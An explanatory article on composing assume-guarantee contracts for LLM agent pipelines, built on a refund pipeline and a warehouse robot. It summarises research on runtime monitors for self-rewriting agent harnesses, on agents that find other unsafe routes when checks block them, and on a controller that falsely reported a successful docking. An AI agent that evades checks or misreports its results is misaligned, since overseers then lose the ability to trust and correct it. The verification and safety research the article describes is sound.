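*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

A pair of composed components guarantees everything that each component guarantees. The pair assumes that both components' assumptions hold or that at least one guarantee fails. Runs in which a guarantee fails can't occur while both components comply with their contracts, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them. The surroundings only have to make both assumptions true in the remaining runs, where one component's guarantee may already ensure part of what the other assumes.

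### Two contracts from the refund pipeline

Suppose the shop has corrected the units and writes these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent | The order record shows the right price | `amount` is the right refund, in dollars |
| Payment tool | `amount` is in dollars, and a person has approved it | The customer receives exactly `amount` dollars |

When both guarantees hold and the order record is right, the pricing agent writes the amount in dollars. This meets the payment tool's first requirement, so nobody outside the pair has to check the units. The payment tool also needs a person's approval, which neither component supplies, so approval becomes an assumption of the pair as a whole. The pair therefore works if the order record is right and a person has approved the amount.

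The shop can now add the approver, who guarantees to have checked the amount if the preview shows what will actually leave the account. This replaces the assumption about approval with one about the preview. Any assumptions that remain after the shop adds the last component must be true, but no part of the pipeline guarantees them.

The calculation fails with the original pricing agent, which guarantees an amount in cents. In every run with a correct order record, either the agent breaks its guarantee or the payment tool gets the wrong unit. No surroundings can make the pair work, and the shop would know this before sending any money. Programs such as *Pacti* (2023) can do such calculations once someone has written the contracts in a suitable notation. However, the contracts have to state the units. If both mention only "a number", the calculation succeeds and the customer still gets $4,500.

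### Working out what a new component must do

If the shop asks a coding agent to write a new pricing agent, "compute the right refund" is an incomplete requirement. The missing part can be calculated. If the whole system should satisfy (*A*, *G*) and the existing components together satisfy (*A*′, *G*′), the new component's contract is the quotient

(*A* ∩ *G*′, (*G* ∩ *A*′) ∪ ¬(*A* ∩ *G*′)).

The quotient is the least demanding requirement on the new component that still makes the system work. The component may rely on the system's assumptions and its neighbours' guarantees, and it must deliver the system's guarantee and everything its neighbours assume. For the pricing agent, the neighbours' assumptions add the requirement to write the amount in dollars.

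*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) tested this on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crossed its path. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had to supply the controller, and everything else was fixed. The model failed to write an acceptable controller from scratch, so it chose from a menu of 384 designs.

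A requirement derived from the quotient admitted 12 designs, all of which kept the worker safe even when the other components performed as badly as their contracts allowed. A requirement that covered only the robot's mission admitted 112 designs, 88 of which were unsafe under the same conditions. However, the stricter requirement excluded at least 12 of the 24 safe designs that the mission requirement admitted.

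Ordinary tests didn't reveal the difference. One of the unsafe designs kept the worker safe in all 30 standard episodes. The researchers then searched for a setting in which the neighbouring components operated at the limits of what their contracts allowed. In that setting, the design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 episodes, once to within 0.14 m.

Testing a component alone can miss such problems entirely, because perfect stand-ins for the neighbouring components have no assumptions for it to violate. In another case, the robot's localisation software guaranteed an accurate position only if the robot hadn't turned too fast before stopping. A controller that turned too fast passed every mission-only test, but in the full simulation it reported a successful docking in all 9 episodes while the robot stood 0.26 m from the dock.

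The model also chose a safe design when given a plain-language task that listed all the neighbours' limits. This was a single choice, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling the designer what the neighbours assume. The algebra is more useful when a neighbour's contract changes, because software can recompute the requirement and nobody has to remember which line to edit.

### When each part relies on the other

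Suppose the pricing agent's makers promise a correct amount provided that the approver corrects any mistakes. The approver promises to approve only correct amounts provided that the agent computes them properly. Together, these promises do not ensure a correct amount, because each applies only if the other party does its part.

That doesn't follow. If the agent writes $4,500 and the approver accepts it, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption failed. The composition formula correctly guarantees only that the two are both right or both wrong, and it assumes that something outside the pair prevents them from both being wrong.

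Some circular arguments work. Suppose two agents take turns updating the total refunded on an order, and each promises to pass on a correct total if it received one. The total starts at zero, which is correct, so the first update is correct, and so is every later one. Each promise depends only on an earlier update by the other agent, and the starting total is correct without either promise. The agent and the approver have no such starting point.

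The warehouse robot's perception software and controller depend on each other. The software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, and the controller decides how to turn partly from the locations the software reports. Damera and colleagues count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held at every moment up to then, so two components' failures can't each be excused by the other.

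They also warn that the algebra ignores cause and effect. A requirement can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to meet, for example because it depends on information that hasn't arrived. One of the robot's rules limited its turning speed during the two seconds before each stop, although the controller might not yet have information that a stop was coming. Their reference controller avoided this problem by always turning slowly.

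### Components that usually comply

A language model will occasionally violate almost any guarantee, so the guarantee must include a probability. Suppose that, when their assumptions hold, the intake agent, the pricing agent and the payment tool violate their guarantees with probability at most 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, respectively. Suppose also that each relies only on the components before it and on outside conditions that hold.

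If a refund goes wrong, some component was the first to break its guarantee. The earlier components had kept theirs, so this component's assumption held. Every bad refund therefore involves at least one of the three kinds of failure, and the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of their chances:

P(the whole holds) ≥ 1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.94.

This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound in terms of success rates, as 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.94. It also gives an exact version that multiplies the rates, which comes to about 0.941 here. The exact version doesn't require independence either, but each rate has to come from runs in which all the earlier parts succeeded. If the outside conditions fail in 1% of runs, perhaps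 because some order records are wrong, the additive bound drops to 0.93.

The bound gets weaker as the chain grows. With a failure rate of 1% for each part:

| Number of parts | Guaranteed success rate | Success rate if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% |

The guarantee has to allow for the worst case, in which no two failures occur in the same run. This barely weakens the guarantee when there are few parts and failures are rare, but with a hundred parts the bound on the success rate is useless. Agents that run on the same model probably often fail together, which would put the true success rate well above the bound. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a system could therefore meet its safety target and still be impossible to certify.

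Uncertainty in the measurements adds up too. If three parts each pass all 299 tests that the shop used for its handoff rule, their combined failure rate can be put below 3%, but with perhaps only 85% confidence instead of 95%. To keep 95% confidence, each part would have to pass 408 tests without a failure.

More seriously, the rates hold only for the mix of inputs tested. Suppose the pricing agent fails on 1% of ordinary orders and 11% of clearance orders, and a fifth of the test cases are clearance orders, so its measured failure rate is 3%. If clearance orders rise to three fifths during a big sale, the failure rate rises to 7% and the bound for the pipeline falls from 94% to 90%, although no component has changed. The warehouse robot's tests show how large such a difference can be. Bensalem and colleagues add that the usual statistics don't fit the steps within a run, because each step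 depends on the text before it.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. This theorem seems to rule out compositional verification.

The proof uses three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule that whoever has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ also gets *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe because the rule doesn't apply to it, but the two agents combined have both capabilities and so get *f*. At the shop, *u*₁ could be changing the account that receives a customer's refunds, *u*₂ sending refunds, and *f* sending the shop's money to a stranger. An agent that can only edit accounts can't move money, and one that can only send refunds has to use the account on file.

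The failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, one of the two agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have long studied privileges that become dangerous when combined.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't conflict with contract composition. "This agent can't reach *f* alone" is a guarantee about one agent, and two such guarantees don't imply that the pair can't reach *f*. The composition formula yields *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂, and someone still has to show that the desired property follows from it, which it doesn't in this case.

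If the refund agent instead guaranteed that money goes only to the card that paid for the order, no stranger would get paid, whatever the other agent did to the account on file. Spera's model cannot express this kind of guarantee, because in it an agent that holds both capabilities always gets the third. The paper's claim that no architecture can check components individually and have a formal guarantee for the whole is therefore too broad. It is true of architectures that only test each component for safety in isolation.

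Spera's better argument against relying on contracts is that they only cover properties somebody thought to state. If nobody at the shop had considered strangers' accounts, nobody would have tried the proof. Spera instead proposes computing everything a set of capabilities can lead to and keeping a list of the smallest dangerous combinations. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a combination on the list. Compiling the list can be very slow, though checking against it is quick. Someone still has to write down the rules and decide which results are forbidden.

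In 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool runs, at least one capability depended on several others at once. Most of these combinations are harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight, so the figure doesn't measure how many systems are unsafe. Spera works for Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for actual failures. Some agents now rewrite parts of their own harness, such as memory, prompts and tools, based on experience. In one illustration, an update to the prompt adds Bob to the people who may use the saved bank accounts, and an update to the memory saves a new account. Either update is fine alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

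For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and the updates hadn't made the agent less useful. They planted no malicious updates.

| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe together | Triples unsafe only when all three were present |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested |
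| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

The rates differ about tenfold between benchmarks and come from one model, Qwen3-32B, so they aren't a forecast for real systems. The triples are a harder problem because testing every pair would have missed them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten versions each of the memory, prompts and tools produce 1,300 pairs and triples, and one more version of any of them adds 120. The researchers instead built a monitor that checks a combination only when an action is about to use it. It left failures in at most 1.27% of cases and had to check between a fifth and a third of the actions. Because the monitor works at runtime, it doesn't prove anything about runs that haven't happened.

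In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) found the same pattern in models of agent protocols, where properties that held for MCP or A2A alone could fail when a bridge connected the two.

### One workflow, several local programs

Researchers have made more progress in proving properties of the order of messages than of their content. A session type describes which messages a conversation contains and in what order. With multiparty session types, a developer writes one protocol for all the participants, and software derives each participant's part from it, a step called projection.

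Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, apply a related method to language-model agents with an open-source Python tool called ZipperGen. The developer writes a global workflow. For the refund, in simplified notation, it could be:

```
msg Intake(case) -> Pricing(case)
act Pricing: amount = compute_refund(case)
msg Pricing(amount) -> Approver(amount)
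act Approver: ok = review(amount)
if ok @ Approver then
    msg Approver(amount) -> Payment(amount)
    act Payment: receipt = pay_refund(amount)
else
    act Approver: note = record_refusal(amount)
```

A `msg` line sends a message and an `act` line is work that one component does alone, such as a model call, a tool call or a human decision. Every choice has an owner, here the approver. ZipperGen projects the workflow by giving each component only the lines that concern it:

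| Component | Local program |
|---|---|
| Intake agent | Send the case to the pricing agent |
| Pricing agent | Receive the case, compute the amount, send it to the approver |
| Approver | Receive the amount, review it and tell the payment tool the decision. If it is yes, send the amount. Otherwise, record the refusal |
| Payment tool | Wait for the decision. If it is yes, receive the amount and pay. Otherwise, stop |

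ZipperGen adds the message announcing the decision, which wasn't in the workflow, because the payment tool has no access to the approver's choice and otherwise couldn't determine whether to wait for an amount. Ordinary multiparty session types instead require participants who don't take part in a choice to behave consistently whichever way it goes. That rules out some workflows, whereas ZipperGen can project any well-typed one.

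Each `msg` line becomes a send in one local program and a matching receive in another. Bollig and colleagues prove that, whatever the models write, the local programs are deadlock-free, meaning any partly finished run can still be completed. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Session types normally assume that software can check each participant's code in advance. Sikaroudi notes that this is impossible for a language model, which is why Concordat enforces its protocol at run time. ZipperGen avoids the problem by keeping the model inside an `act` line, where it can't decide whom to message next.

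Inside those lines, only the type of the result is checked. If `compute_refund` returns 4500, the workflow continues because 4500 is a number, even if the amount is wrong. The proof also assumes that every loop ends, and Bollig and colleagues leave for future work the case where a model call never returns, so a payment tool that hangs can still leave everyone waiting. The proof also doesn't cover locks that agents take outside the workflow, like the forks in DPBench.

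Projection preserves the order that the developer wrote, even if it is a bad one. In the paper's introductory example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then straight on to the agent that carries it out, so the agent can finish before the reviewer has read the plan. This order is deliberate, and the workflow is free of deadlocks, but a shop that used the same pattern for refunds could pay a refund before anyone had reviewed it.

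A small experiment shows that a valid workflow can still give the wrong answer. Bollig and colleagues asked six older models to write workflows that split an arithmetic problem among three calculators and made the whole answer 0 if the problem involved division by zero. Three of the models never produced a valid workflow. The other three produced 28 that passed ZipperGen's checks. All 28 ran to the end, but 6 gave the wrong answer. Most of the wrong workflows came from GPT-4.1, whose workflows were always valid but gave the right answer in only 6 of 10 cases. The wrong workflows set only the division to 0, not the whole answer, and returned −10.

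### How far this has come for language-model agents

Contracts work best where the component is ordinary code. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, combine language models with a model checker, a program that searches for inputs that make code fail. In one example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are there. A language model first proposes a weak precondition, that the address isn't empty. The checker finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes. The language model then proposes that four bytes must be readable, and the checker confirms that the function is safe under this condition. When the tool later checks code that calls the function, it uses the contract instead of the function's body and verifies that each caller meets the precondition.

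The researchers follow the principle "agents propose, solvers verify", so a model's bad guess isn't accepted without a solver's check. The results hold only up to a chosen number of steps and only for the callers visible to the verification tool. The researchers acknowledge that inferring contracts from code can also write a mistake into the contract as if someone had intended it. They reduce this risk by also looking at how other code calls the function. In the original refund pipeline, the calling code and the refund tool used different units and neither stated them, so checking the callers might not have helped.

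The shop could use such a tool today on the function that converts cents to dollars, but not on the intake agent. Nobody has a formal definition of a good complaint summary, and no checker can work through everything a large model might write.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. They consider specification the main obstacle. On one benchmark, language models translated plain language into a formal planning notation with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Current models probably do better, but a person still has to judge whether a translated policy matches what the shop meant.

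The review also describes a "verifier tax". In one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The tax varies, since ContrAgent showed almost none on SOPBench. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, so these numbers could change a lot.

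Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the problem by when information becomes available. For a care robot that must visit three rooms, one layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot moves. A second checks whether the building is in a state for which the robot has been certified, and a third monitors speed and force during the visit. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, which allows their probabilities to be combined.

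This is a sensible way to organise checks, but the paper reports no experiment and its numbers are illustrative. Its claim that three layers are the minimum is hard to refute, because a single component that did everything would count as containing all three. The framework covers one agent, and the researchers regard extending it to several as the most important next step. Xiao and colleagues likewise describe ContrAgent's contracts as only a first step toward composing contracts for agents.

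The warehouse robot comes closest to the full method, with a requirement computed from the neighbouring components' contracts and a component chosen by a language model. However, the evidence that the component complies still comes from tests. Thirty episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less than 9.5% of the time. The neighbouring components were also conventional robot software, not other language models. For a pipeline of several language-model agents, developers can therefore prove properties of the message order and the code between agents, but they can only measure how often the agents themselves behave correctly.

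The shop can still prove a useful property if that property doesn't depend on the agents. Suppose a model checker has verified that the payment tool's code never lets refunds on an order total more than the original card charge. If the record of the charge is right and no agent has another route to the money, no customer can receive more than they paid, whatever the agents write. This rules out the $4,500 refund. It doesn't prove that every customer receives the *right* refund, because that also depends on the intake agent detecting the words "store credit only", and the shop has only measured how often the agent does so.
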